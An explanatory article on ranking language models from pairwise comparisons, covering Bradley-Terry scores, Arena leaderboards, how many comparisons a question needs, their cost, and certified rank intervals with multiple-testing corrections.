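# Ranking language models with a limited number of comparisons

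## How language models are ranked from pairwise comparisons

Pairwise comparison is a way of ranking language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking a judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better. An evaluator collects many of these judgments, computes a score for each model from its wins and losses, and sorts the models by score. The method suits requests that have no answer key, such as writing a condolence letter, because most people can still say which of two answers they prefer. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked users to choose between answers instead of grading them, because it is difficult to hold a large crowd to one grading rubric.

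Verdicts are noisy, though, because two people can disagree about the same pair of answers, and a model that writes well about cooking may do poorly with contracts. After a few dozen comparisons, luck still affects the ranking a good deal. The size of that effect depends largely on the comparison budget, the total number of comparisons the evaluator can pay for.

### One comparison

Arena is a website that runs this procedure in public. University researchers launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later went by the name LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, and Arena draws two models, sends the prompt to both and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor votes for the better answer; LMArena told its users they could also call the two tied or both below standard. After the vote, Arena reveals the names and draws new models for the next response, according to its *How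 to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Arena does not count votes cast with the names already visible towards the ranking, citing fairness and the risk of bias in its *FAQ*.

Arena calls each comparison a "battle" and its verdict a "vote". "Comparison" is plainer and also fits evaluations outside Arena, where the judge may be a paid specialist or another language model instructed to pick the better answer. A model judge costs far less than a human judge but has its own biases.

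### From verdicts to scores

Raw win rates make a poor score, because a model that meets only weak opponents wins often. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each language model i a single score s_i and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores, the score gap:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_i − s_j)/400))

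The 10 and the 400 in the formula are conventions from the Elo system for rating chess players. They define the Arena point so that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For a gap of 35 points, 35/400 is 0.0875, ten to the power of −0.0875 is 0.818, and 1/(1 + 0.818) is 0.55, so the model with the higher score wins 55% of the time. A gap of 100 points gives 64%, and one of 5 points gives 50.7%. Statisticians often write the formula with e in place of 10, as Chiang and colleagues do. Multiplying their scores by 400/ln 10, about 174, converts them to Arena points.

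The evaluator estimates the unknown scores from the judges' verdicts. For any set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each verdict. The fitted scores are the ones that make the full set of verdicts most probable. If every comparison is weighted equally, each model's predicted number of wins under the fitted scores equals its actual number of wins, which can be used to check the arithmetic.

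Chatbot Arena at first reported Elo ratings, which change after every comparison by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the comparisons, which makes sense for a chess player who improves over the years but makes little sense for a model that stays the same. According to University of Michigan (2025), Chatbot Arena switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023. In the tests described there, Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when all models had similar numbers of comparisons. The ranking code that LMArena has published since then reweights the data to treat models with fewer comparisons fairly.

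Take an invented evaluation of eight models, A to H. Human judges make 5,600 comparisons, 200 for each of the 28 possible pairs, and must always name a winner. The fit gives these scores:

| Model | Score (Arena points) | Wins in 1,400 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 834 |
| B | 45 | 801 |
| C | 40 | 790 |
| D | 5 | 711 |
| E | 0 | 700 |
| F | −10 | 677 |
| G | −60 | 565 |
| H | −80 | 522 |

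The evaluator wants to know which models are in the top three. By score, these are A, B and C. That result depends mostly on C's 35-point lead over D, which corresponds to C winning 55 of every 100 comparisons between them.

### What the scores mean

Adding 1,000 to every score in the table would not change any predicted win rate, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The data therefore determine only these differences, and the choice of zero is a convention. The eight scores in the table average zero. Chiang and colleagues instead set one model's score to zero, and Arena adds 1,000 to bring its scores into the range of chess ratings, a step it calls "purely cosmetic".

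Each leaderboard has its own zero, so differences between scores on separate boards are meaningless. One example is the 297-point gap in late November 2026 between the leader in web development, at 1,824 points, and the leader in text, at 1,527, as reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly digest of Arena's leaderboards.

Because predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, an evaluator can also compare models that were never compared directly. Suppose X beats Y in 64% of comparisons and Y beats Z in 64%. Each gap is 100 points, so X is 200 points above Z and should beat it 76% of the time. Longer chains work too, provided that comparisons link every model to the rest. This method assumes that one number sums up a model's strength, which rules out cycles in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Real preferences may well contain such cycles, for instance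 if one model is strong at code and another at prose. Chiang and colleagues note that the fitted scores still behave predictably in large samples when the assumption fails, as long as the evaluator computes the error bars with a robust formula. The scores are then the best single-number summary of the verdicts, but the prediction for a particular pair can be inaccurate.

The formula doesn't cover ties, which have made up over a third of the votes in Chatbot Arena data, so whoever computes the ranking must decide how to count them. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three standard treatments: counting a tie as a win for both sides, counting it as half a win for each, or dropping it. If X beats Y 40 times, loses 20 times and ties 40 times, counting ties as half a win each makes the record 60 to 40, a gap of 70 points. Dropping the ties leaves 40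 to 20, a gap of 120 points, while counting them as a win for both gives 80 to 60, a gap of 50 points. The choice of treatment can therefore more than double X's lead.

*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each model. Elo ratings treat ties similarly. As *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) explains, a draw lowers the higher rating and raises the lower one. A more careful option is Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives ties their own probability, highest between equally strong models, and estimates from the data how often they occur. A published gap between two models is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

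### Confidence intervals, and why ranks are harder

Another 5,600 comparisons, with other prompts and judges, would give somewhat different scores, and a confidence interval shows how much they might vary. If C won 110 of its 200 comparisons with D, those comparisons alone give a 95% interval for C's true win rate against D of about 48% to 62%, or from 13 Arena points behind D to 84 ahead. The 95% is the interval's coverage, which means that if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. The true value is what endless comparisons would give with the same kinds of prompts and judges, so the interval doesn't account for an unrepresentative choice of either.

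Those 200 verdicts alone therefore do not show that C is better than D. The fit also uses the results of C and D against A or H to estimate the gap between C and D.

Arena shows an interval beside each score. In the IT之家 table, Gemini 4 Carbon leads the text board with 1,527 ±10 after 4,262 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 (High) has 1,503 ±3 after 84,188 votes. The Claude model has about twenty times as many votes, and its interval is about a third as wide.

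A rank is harder to estimate than a score. Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models with a higher true score. New comparisons change a score gradually, but a rank stays the same and then jumps. In the example, B has 801 wins and C has 790. If C had won six more of its 200 comparisons with B, C would be second and B third, although neither score would have changed by even three points. Swapping C and D would take forty such reversals. The same data can therefore be fairly good evidence that C is in the top three but very weak evidence that it is third.

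A model's rank also depends on the other models on the board, so it can change when a new model is added. Meta's Muse Wonder slipped from third to fourth on Arena's text board in the week that Gemini 4 Neon entered above it. Ranks are even less stable when scores are close. On Arena (2026)'s page for 22 November, the models in sixth to tenth place lie within three points of one another, from 1,504 to 1,501, and a gain of four points would lift the tenth to sixth. That page puts Claude Opus 4.6 (High) seventh and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth. IT之家 published the reverse order a day later, with Fable 5.2's score one point higher.

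### What a leaderboard can report

The simplest rank to publish is the point rank, a model's place in the list sorted by fitted score. Arena calls it the raw rank and gives every model a different one, however close the scores. A point rank is a best guess at a model's place and does not show how certain that place is.

A rank interval is the range of ranks that a model could hold given the data, at a stated error rate. Arena calls its version the "rank spread" and derives it from the scores' confidence intervals. In March 2026, the leader on Arena's board for questions about images had a score of 1,288 ±8 points and a rank spread of 1 to 4, so three other models might have been at least as good (Arena, 2026).

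A certificate is narrower. It is an answer, again at a stated error rate, to a question the evaluator fixed in advance, such as "is C in the top three?". The data may certify that C is in the top three, rule it out, or leave the question unresolved. If the spread of 1 to 4 were valid at its stated error rate, it would certify that the leader of that board is among the top four models, but leave unresolved whether it is the best. A certificate can also require far fewer comparisons than a full ordering. For example, the evaluator can certify A, B and C as the top three without finding out whether B is better than C.

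### Why comparisons are scarce even at Arena

On 22 November 2026, Arena's text board covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Those models form 90,951 pairs, so the average pair had about 102 votes, roughly half the number in the invented example. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 50 models and 243,329 votes, or about 199 per pair. The number of votes has grown 38-fold since then, but the average per pair has halved because the number of pairs grew faster. Votes are also spread unevenly across pairs. Many old models are no longer offered to voters, so they will never be compared with the new ones. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), new and leading models may appear more often than the rest, and each needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it.

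Splitting votes by task category leaves even fewer for each pair of models. When Arena introduced a board for expert-level prompts in November 2025, 5.5% of all prompts qualified, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). At that rate, a pair with 102 votes overall would have fewer than six on the expert board. Arena added eight occupational boards the same day, including mathematics and law, and a board for 3D work on 24 November 2026. That month, the top model in web development had 2,042 votes and an interval of ±16 points, and it led the runner-up by five points.

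Generating the answers also costs money. Arena puts the median cost of a task at 5 cents for the leader of its text board and 46 cents for Claude Fable 5.1 (Max). Every comparison needs two answers, so the answers for 5,600 comparisons would cost about 5,000 dollars at the higher price. Judging them often costs more, since a judge has to read two long reports or try out two working web pages to reach one verdict. To collect more votes, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles since March 2026, and in May it began counting those votes, none of which are ties, on its leaderboards. A law firm that wants to rank eight models on its own contracts has no crowd of voters and has to pay a lawyer for each comparison.

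## How many comparisons a question needs

An evaluator who pays for every comparison can estimate the total cost before collecting any. The estimate depends on how small a score gap the evaluator wants to detect and how often the test may be wrong. When two models are equally good, a test at the 5% level still finds a difference 5% of the time. A test can also miss a real gap. The chance of detecting a gap of a given size is the test's power, and 80% is a common target.

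### Two models

Suppose the better model's true win rate is ½ + δ, so that a win rate of 55% means δ = 0.05. After n comparisons, the observed win rate will miss the true one by an amount whose typical size, the standard error, is about 1/(2√n) for models of similar strength. At the 5% level, the evaluator names a winner only if the observed rate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. If δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed rate would clear that bar only half the time. For 80% power, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving δ = 2.8/(2√n) for n gives

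n = 1.96/δ²

The 1.96 in this formula is 2.8²/4, and it equals the earlier 1.96 only by coincidence. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the rule becomes 2.63/δ², which *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends to evaluators.

Near a win rate of one half, each Arena point of score gap adds about 0.144 percentage points to the win rate. Detecting a gap with 80% power therefore takes roughly n = 950,000/gap² comparisons, where the gap is in Arena points. Halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

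| Score gap (Arena points) | Better model's win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 | 130 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 | 510 |
| 35 | 55.0% | 780 | 1,040 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 | 12,700 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 | 51,000 |

The formula nearly matches the sample size calculated for a real study. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested whether language models that judge medical answers favour their own, and calculated in advance that it needed about 114 observations to detect a win rate of 65% with 90% power. The formula gives 117, which is slightly high because it uses the standard error for evenly matched models, and that is a little too large at 65%.

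The evaluator doesn't know the gap beforehand. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons and gives an example in which one model wins 56% of 50. Using that win rate in the formula gives 731 comparisons at 90% power. But with only 50 comparisons, the 95% interval for the true win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. Fewer than 70 comparisons would be enough if the true rate were 70%, but no number would be enough if it were 50%. An evaluator can use a pilot of this size to detect a wide gap, but not to decide how many comparisons a narrow one needs. Planning for the smallest gap that would change the decision is safer. If the law firm would pay extra only for a model that wins at least 55% of comparisons, it should plan for a 35-point gap regardless of the pilot result.

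When the required number exceeds the budget, Lee advises switching to a fixed set of focused prompts, arguing that they produce wider margins. The evidence for this is thin, since the median margin δ on MT-Bench, which uses such a set, was 0.285 across 15 pairs of models, lower than the 0.321 across 34 pairs in Chatbot Arena. Both margins are wide, and at the Arena median 26 comparisons are enough for 90% power. But 6 of the 34 Arena pairs had a margin of 0.10 or less, and a typical pair among those six needed about 500 comparisons.

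The true requirement can exceed the table's figure for two reasons. First, the formula counts only comparisons with a winner, so if judges call a third of all comparisons ties, getting 780 with a winner takes 1,170. Second, it assumes that verdicts are independent. A preference that affects all the verdicts, such as one judge's liking for long answers, doesn't average out as comparisons accumulate. Lee calculated that, for a win rate of 55%, a correlation of 0.0001 between any two verdicts on a pair of models raises the requirement from 1,051 to 1,174 comparisons, and that with a correlation of 0.001 no number of comparisons reaches 90% power. In Chatbot Arena's data, allowing for correlation within prompts made practically no difference, because visitors rarely send the same prompt twice. A firm whose two lawyers judge every comparison has less reason to assume independence.

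### Several models at once

With more than two models, each pair gets only part of the budget, but comparisons with other models also help estimate the pair's gap. In the example, C and D were compared 200 times. The calculation is easiest on the logit scale, which measures a gap as the natural logarithm of the odds, with one unit equal to about 174 Arena points. On that scale, m comparisons between two evenly matched models estimate their gap with a variance of 4/m. For m = 200, the variance is 0.02 and the standard error, its square root, is 0.141, or 24.6 Arena points.

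We can account for the other models' contribution by treating the data as an electrical network, as Han, Luo and Xu (2026) do in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. Each model is a junction, and each pair that judges have compared is a resistor. Its resistance is the variance of the gap estimated from that pair's comparisons alone. In large samples, if the comparisons are not too lopsided across the network, the variance of the fitted gap between two models equals the resistance between their junctions when current can flow along every route.

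In an even round robin, in which all k models meet each other m times, every resistor has the same resistance, r = 4/m. A current from C to D can take the direct resistor or a detour through any of the k − 2 other models. Each detour passes through two resistors in a row, so its resistance is 2r. By symmetry, the models in the middle all sit at the same voltage, no current flows between them, and the detours act as separate parallel routes. The reciprocals of parallel resistances add up:

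1/r + (k − 2)/(2r) = k/(2r)

The variance of the gap is therefore 2r/k, or 8/(km). There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so a total of n comparisons gives m = 2n/(k(k − 1)) for each. Substituting this makes the variance 4(k − 1)/n, and

standard error of a score gap = 2 × √((k − 1)/n) on the logit scale = 347 × √((k − 1)/n) Arena points

For eight models and 5,600 comparisons, this comes to 12.3 points, half the 24.6 points from direct comparisons alone. (Allowing for the actual differences between the eight scores raises it to about 12.4.) Direct comparisons supply 2/k of the information about a gap, here a quarter, and indirect comparisons through other models supply the rest. The indirect part depends on the assumption that one score per model describes every pairing. The 3,000 comparisons that involved neither C nor D add almost nothing to the estimate of their gap, though they make the estimates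 of other gaps more precise.

A gap of 2.8 standard errors again gives 80% power, so the budget for an even round robin is

n = 950,000 × (k − 1)/gap²

This is k − 1 times as many comparisons as a two-model test needs for the same gap, and it gives equal precision for every pair. The example's 5,600 comparisons can detect a gap as small as 34 points, just enough for the 35 points between C and D. With direct comparisons alone, the smallest detectable gap would be 69 points. Spreading the same 5,600 comparisons over 16 models would raise the smallest detectable gap from 34 points to 50. These figures are for a single gap that the evaluator names in advance, and making many claims at once requires more comparisons.

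### Which questions cost more

The same rule gives the number of comparisons needed to answer different questions about the eight models. In every row except the second, the evaluator runs an even round robin of all eight.

| Question | Gap that decides it | Comparisons for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Which six models are best? | F over G, 50 points | 2,700 |
| Is A better than B? (comparing only these two) | A over B, 15 points | 4,200 |
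| Which three are best? | C over D, 35 points | 5,400 |
| Which one is best? | A over B, 15 points | 29,500 |
| What is the full order? | B over C and D over E, 5 points each | at least 265,000 |

Each figure counts only the comparisons needed to resolve the deciding gap. The full order takes more comparisons than its entry shows, because all seven pairs of neighbours must be ranked correctly. If the scores were evenly spaced, finding the top three would take about as many comparisons as finding the best model. Here it takes less than a fifth as many, because the gap below C happens to be wide.

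The gap at the boundary matters because it affects how hard it is to tell whether C or D belongs in the top three. If C and D swapped scores and everything else stayed the same, the top three would change, so a reliable method must be able to distinguish the swapped case from the original. Only comparisons that involve C or D can help, and if the gap is small, the probability of each result is almost the same in both cases. The evidence from one comparison shrinks with the square of the gap. Swapping B and C instead would leave the top three unchanged, so the five-point gap between them does not affect the number of comparisons needed.

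Chen and Suh (2015), in *Spectral MLE*, turned this idea into a theorem. They studied evaluations that pick pairs at random without looking at the results so far, and converted each score s into a strength w = 10^(s/400), so that odds are ratios of strengths. For the top three in the example, their separation measure is

Δ = (w_C − w_D)/w_A

that is, the drop in strength at the boundary as a fraction of the strongest model's strength. They proved that the number of comparisons needed to find the top group exactly grows in proportion to k × ln k/Δ². With fewer than some constant times this number, every ranking method fails too often on at least one set of scores. The factor ln k is there because every model must end up on the right side of the boundary, and with more models it becomes likelier that luck carries one of them across.

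Chen and Suh reached this limit with a special two-stage method. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2017) showed that the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, with a mild penalty on extreme scores, reaches it too. A better fitting method can therefore reduce the number of comparisons needed by at most a constant factor.

The number of comparisons needed for a full order grows much faster with the number of models. If the strengths of k models stay within a fixed range, the k − 1 gaps between them must fit in that range, so the smallest gap shrinks as models are added. Chen and Suh concluded that the total number of comparisons must then grow at least as fast as k³ × ln k. At that rate, doubling the number of models multiplies the number of comparisons by more than eight.

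These results assume a plan fixed in advance. An evaluator can instead choose each pair based on earlier verdicts, and *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) derives the minimum number of comparisons for that case. Each model's score is its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The minimum is proportional to the sum of 1/(distance)² over all models. For a model in the top group, the distance is the difference between its score and that of the best model outside the group. For a model outside the group, it is the difference between its score and that of the weakest member.

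In the example, C and D need 314 units each, while G needs 39 and H needs 27. The eight models need about 1,460 units in total. A fixed plan gives every model the same 314 units as C and D, the models at the boundary, for a total of about 2,510. Ignoring constants and logarithms, adaptive collection could therefore save about two fifths of the budget here. It can save more elsewhere; for example, *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) reports ranking models with roughly 7 to 22% of the full budget.

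Heckel and colleagues also proved that assuming the Bradley-Terry model reduces the minimum number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as no win rate is close to 0 or 100%. This is consistent with the large contribution of indirect comparisons, because ranking models by total wins also uses them, without assuming any formula.

None of these theorems can replace the budget formula, because their constants are loose or unspecified. For the top three in the example, at a 5% error rate, the constant that Heckel and colleagues give for Bradley-Terry models guarantees only that an adaptive method needs at least about 240 comparisons on average. The theorems are useful for predicting how the number of comparisons needed will change when there are more models to rank or the boundary gap narrows.

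### Budgets in practice

Arena's April 2026 policy sets a minimum of 1,000 votes, down from 3,000 in the May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025). The earlier policy allowed fewer votes if the confidence interval already separated the model from its neighbours. It also sampled new models five times as often as ordinary ones until they had 3,000 votes.

A new model on an established board is mostly compared with models whose scores are already well known, so nearly all the uncertainty in its score comes from its own votes. With v votes, the standard error is about 347/√v points. This formula agrees well with the published intervals. For Gemini 4 Carbon, which had 4,262 votes, it gives a 95% interval of ±10.4 points, and the board showed ±10.

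By this formula, 1,000 votes give an interval of about ±22 points and 80% power to detect a gap of 31 points from an established model. With 3,000 votes, the interval narrows to ±12 points and the detectable gap to 18. If both models are new, the detectable gaps grow to 44 and 25 points. Chiang and colleagues reported that Chatbot Arena had an average of 8,000 votes per model in January 2024. That is enough to detect a gap of 11 points from an established model.

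Models keep receiving votes after they are listed, so the minimum number of votes required for listing only limits how imprecise a model's first published score can be. That minimum is far too low to determine the order of the top models. Detecting a gap of three points, the difference between sixth and tenth place on the November text board, takes about 105,000 votes for the new model, even if the other model's score is known exactly.

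A smaller budget often produces the right order but too little evidence to confirm it. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) measured how often the order is right by simulating models that answer 30 questions, with a fixed chance of success on each question. The answers were scored right or wrong rather than compared in pairs, but the inverse-square rule applies to both. Two of the simulated models had true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 trials per question, or 2,400 answers from each model, the better one ranked higher 83.7% of the time. This rose to 94.7% with 199 trials per question and 96.9% with 285. The paper's printed ranking for 80 trials puts the two models in the wrong order, and they tie once uncertainty is taken into account.

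If two models are 35 points apart, 95 pairwise comparisons put the better one ahead about 84% of the time, but a test at the 5% level would detect the gap only 16% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about eight times as many comparisons. An 84% chance of picking the better model may be enough for someone choosing between two equally priced models, but someone publishing a ranking usually needs the larger number of comparisons.

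Full rankings are unstable in real data too. Hariri and colleagues ran language models 80 times on each of four mathematics competitions and checked when the ranking stopped changing. The ranking did not settle within 80 trials on one of the competitions with 11 models, or on any of them with 20.

### What a comparison costs

The price of a comparison has two parts, generating the answers and judging them, and the split varies widely between tasks. For short chat answers, generation is cheap. Chiang and colleagues reported that the average answer in Chatbot Arena's early data was 269 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments by which developers bill). *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face post from the EvalEval Coalition, lists output prices of 75 dollars per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even at the higher price,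 an answer of average length costs 2 cents. Answers have become longer since then, and at Arena's median cost for Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), two answers now cost 92 cents.

Judging such answers costs more if the judge is an expert. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students check answers against outside sources before choosing, each comparison took three to five minutes. At four minutes each, the 5,400 comparisons for the top three would take 360 hours. A lawyer charging 300 dollars an hour would cost 20 dollars per comparison, more than twenty times the price of the two answers.

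Agents work through many steps to complete a task, so generating their outputs can cost more than judging them. According to Hugging Face, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs on tasks such as coding and customer service cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that rate, 5,400 comparisons with two runs each would cost about $20,000 before any judging.

PaperBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce a published machine-learning paper, is far more expensive. One attempt by an agent built on OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 dollars, and marking it cost 66 dollars with a cheaper model as judge or about 830 dollars with o1. Each comparison needs two attempts, which cost 932 dollars with the cheaper marking. The 100 comparisons needed for a 100-point gap would therefore cost about 93,000 dollars, and finding the top three of eight agents would cost about 5 million dollars.

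An evaluator can generate fewer answers by reusing them across comparisons. If all eight models answer the same 200 prompts, the example's 5,600 comparisons need only 1,600 answers, instead of 11,200 with fresh prompts each time. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* went further and had each judge rank eight answers at once, which yields 28 pairwise verdicts per question. However, verdicts that share an answer are not independent. One unusually good answer from C can win seven comparisons, so the standard error of 12.3 points would be too small.

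Reuse does not lower the cost of human judging, because the judge still reads every pair. At 20 dollars a comparison, the law firm would need 2,000 dollars for judging to test two models 100 points apart, and 190,000 dollars if they were 10 points apart.

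## Turning scores into ranks that can be certified

With 5,600 comparisons, the gap between any two of the eight models has a standard error of 12.3 points, so its 95% interval is the observed gap ±24 points. Each model's score, measured from the average of zero, has a narrower interval of about ±16 points. An evaluator can derive ranks from either set of intervals. The choice matters most for C and D, which are 35 points apart and fall on opposite sides of the top-three boundary.

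### Arena's rank spread

Arena derives ranks from the intervals for individual scores. It used to publish only the best rank that a model's interval allowed. According to LMArena, this tended to favor new models, whose few votes give them wide intervals. Since November 2025, it has published the worst rank as well. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own.

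In the example, C's interval runs from 24 to 56 and D's from −11 to 21. No interval lies entirely above C's, and only A's and B's also reach above 24, so C's rank spread is 1 to 3. The intervals of A, B and C all lie entirely above D's, and those of E and F overlap it, so D's spread is 4 to 6. By this rule, C is in the top three, although the bottom of its interval is only three points above the top of D's.

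For a single pair of models, checking whether their intervals overlap is too strict. The intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds the sum of their half-widths, here 16 + 16 = 32 points. A direct test uses an interval for the gap itself, which accounts for how unlikely it is that one score is far too high while the other is far too low. That interval excludes zero once the gap exceeds 24 points. When two independent scores have equally wide intervals, the overlap check requires a gap 41% larger than a direct test does. The difference is smaller when one interval is much narrower. For intervals of ±10 and ±3, like those of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 4.6 (High), the overlap check requires 13 points and a direct test about 10.4.

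The overlap check also depends on where the scale's zero is set. If the evaluator set H's score to zero, rather than the average score, every other score would be a gap to H, with an interval of ±24. C and D would then have to be 48 points apart to avoid overlap, so the check would no longer separate them. The interval for the gap between two models is the same wherever the zero is set.

With many models, the overlap check may be too lax, because each interval has 95% coverage on its own and the rule doesn't adjust for the number of pairs. In the example, the rule requires a gap of 32 points, which is 2.6 standard errors of a gap. The scores of two equally good models would differ by more than that only about 1% of the time, but eight models make 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good, the rule would still separate at least one pair about 16% of the time. Limiting the error rate to 5% across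 all 28 pairs would require a larger gap, and C would lose its three points of clearance.

The problem grows with the number of models. If all 427 models on Arena's text board were equally good and had equally wide intervals, the overlap rule would wrongly separate about 500 of the 90,951 pairs. Most of those models are far apart in quality, so the real number of errors must be much smaller, but the rule sets no limit on it.

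### Counting certified gaps

A model's rank depends only on which of its gaps to the other models are positive. This suggests a more direct method, which Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement*, developed for ranking places and school systems. The evaluator computes an interval for every gap, wide enough that all of them together contain the true gaps with 95% probability. A pair is certified if its interval excludes zero. For each model, the evaluator then counts the models certified as better, a, and those certified as worse, b. Among k models, its rank interval runs from

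1 + a to k − b

If every gap interval contains its true gap, every certified ordering is correct. Then at least a models are truly better than the model being ranked and at least b are truly worse, so its true rank lies in the interval. The rank intervals can be wrong only if at least one gap interval doesn't contain its true gap, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same argument to language models, and the R package *csranks* (2024) computes rank intervals of this kind.

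The family-wise error rate is the chance that at least one claim in a set is false. The simplest method for keeping it at 5% across 28 gaps requires a margin of about 38 points instead of 24. The rank interval then determines whether a model can be certified as in the top K. The model is in the top K if its worst rank, k − b, is K or better, and outside the top K if its best rank, 1 + a, is worse than K. Otherwise, the question is unresolved.

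| Model | Score | Better (a) | Worse (b) | Rank interval | Top three? | Rank interval without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 5 | 1–3 | in | 1–3 |
| B | 45 | 0 | 5 | 1–3 | in | 1–3 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 4 | 1–4 | unresolved | 1–3 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3–6 | unresolved | 4–6 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4–6 | out | 4–6 |
| F | −10 | 3 | 2 | 4–6 | out | 4–6 |
| G | −60 | 6 | 0 | 7–8 | out | 7–8 |
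| H | −80 | 6 | 0 | 7–8 | out | 7–8 |

A and B are certified in the top three, and E to H are certified outside it. B is only narrowly certified, since its gap to D is 40 points and the required gap is 38. The remaining place could go to either C or D, because the gap between them is only 35 points. Without the correction, C would appear to be certified in the top three as well.

The rank intervals of C and E both include rank 4, yet the data are enough to certify C as the better model, by 40 points. Overlapping rank intervals therefore do not show that two models are tied, although LMArena tells readers to interpret its rank spreads that way. A table of rank intervals is more useful with a list of the certified pairs.

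Mogstad and colleagues proved that the count remains valid in large samples even when some or all of the true scores are tied or nearly tied, as they usually are at the top of a leaderboard. They also compared it with an earlier method that computes an interval for each score, widens the intervals so that all of them hold at once, and derives ranks from them. In their simulations, the earlier method's rank intervals were never narrower and were usually much wider.

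The ordinary bootstrap is a popular shortcut that works well for scores but fails for ranks when models are nearly tied. The evaluator resamples the comparisons many times, ranks the models each time, and reports the middle 95% of each model's ranks. If twenty models are exactly equal, all of them have rank 1 by the usual definition, because none is better than any other. But a model that did poorly by chance in the original data will place around, say, fifteenth in most of the resampled rankings, so its interval may exclude rank 1. Mogstad and colleagues showed that the coverage of such intervals tends to zero as the number of tied models grows.

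Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, measured how ties affect the coverage of rank intervals on simulated leaderboards of 10 and 30 models. With ties, bootstrapped intervals had an average coverage of 66%, compared with 98% for intervals built by counting certified pairs. Without ties, both methods had coverage of at least 98%.

### How to set the margin

The margin is a multiple of the standard error, and the methods for choosing it differ in how they correct for making many claims at once. With no correction, the margin is 1.96 standard errors for every pair. If all eight models were equally good, this would certify at least one false ordering about half the time.

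The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 28 pairs, each test is allowed an error rate of 0.05/28, or about 0.18%, so a gap must exceed 3.12 standard errors, or 38 points, to certify which model ranks higher. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within 5% however the errors in the gaps are related.

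Holm's method starts with the Bonferroni threshold and relaxes it after each pair that passes. The evaluator sorts the pairs by strength of evidence and tests the strongest at 0.05/28, the next at 0.05/27, and so on until one fails. In the example, 20 pairs exceed the 38-point Bonferroni margin. The strongest of the remaining eight is C against D, which is tested at 0.05/8 and so needs a margin of 34 points. C leads D by 35, so the pair passes and C takes the last place in the top three.

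That certificate is not quite safe, because Holm's method limits the chance of declaring a difference where none exists, while a rank also depends on the direction of each difference. Mogstad and colleagues warn that the method does not in general control errors of direction if it drops both directions of a pair once one is settled. They instead treat "C is better than D" and "D is better than C" as separate hypotheses, which makes 56 in total. After 20 certified orderings, 36 hypotheses remain and the margin is 37 points, so C and D are again unresolved.

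*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, applies Holm's method to nine models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. A reader of the ranking mainly looks at the eight pairs of neighbours, but the library corrects for all 36 pairs because the ranking implies a claim about each. After this correction, the differences within three of the eight neighbouring pairs are not statistically significant, even with 14,042 questions.

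Neither Bonferroni nor Holm accounts for the data that gaps share. If C's score is too high by chance, its gaps to D, E and F are all inflated together, so the 28 gaps offer fewer separate chances of error than 28 unrelated tests would. The multiplier bootstrap measures the size of this reduction. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) uses it in a method that pools data across task categories, but it also works with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

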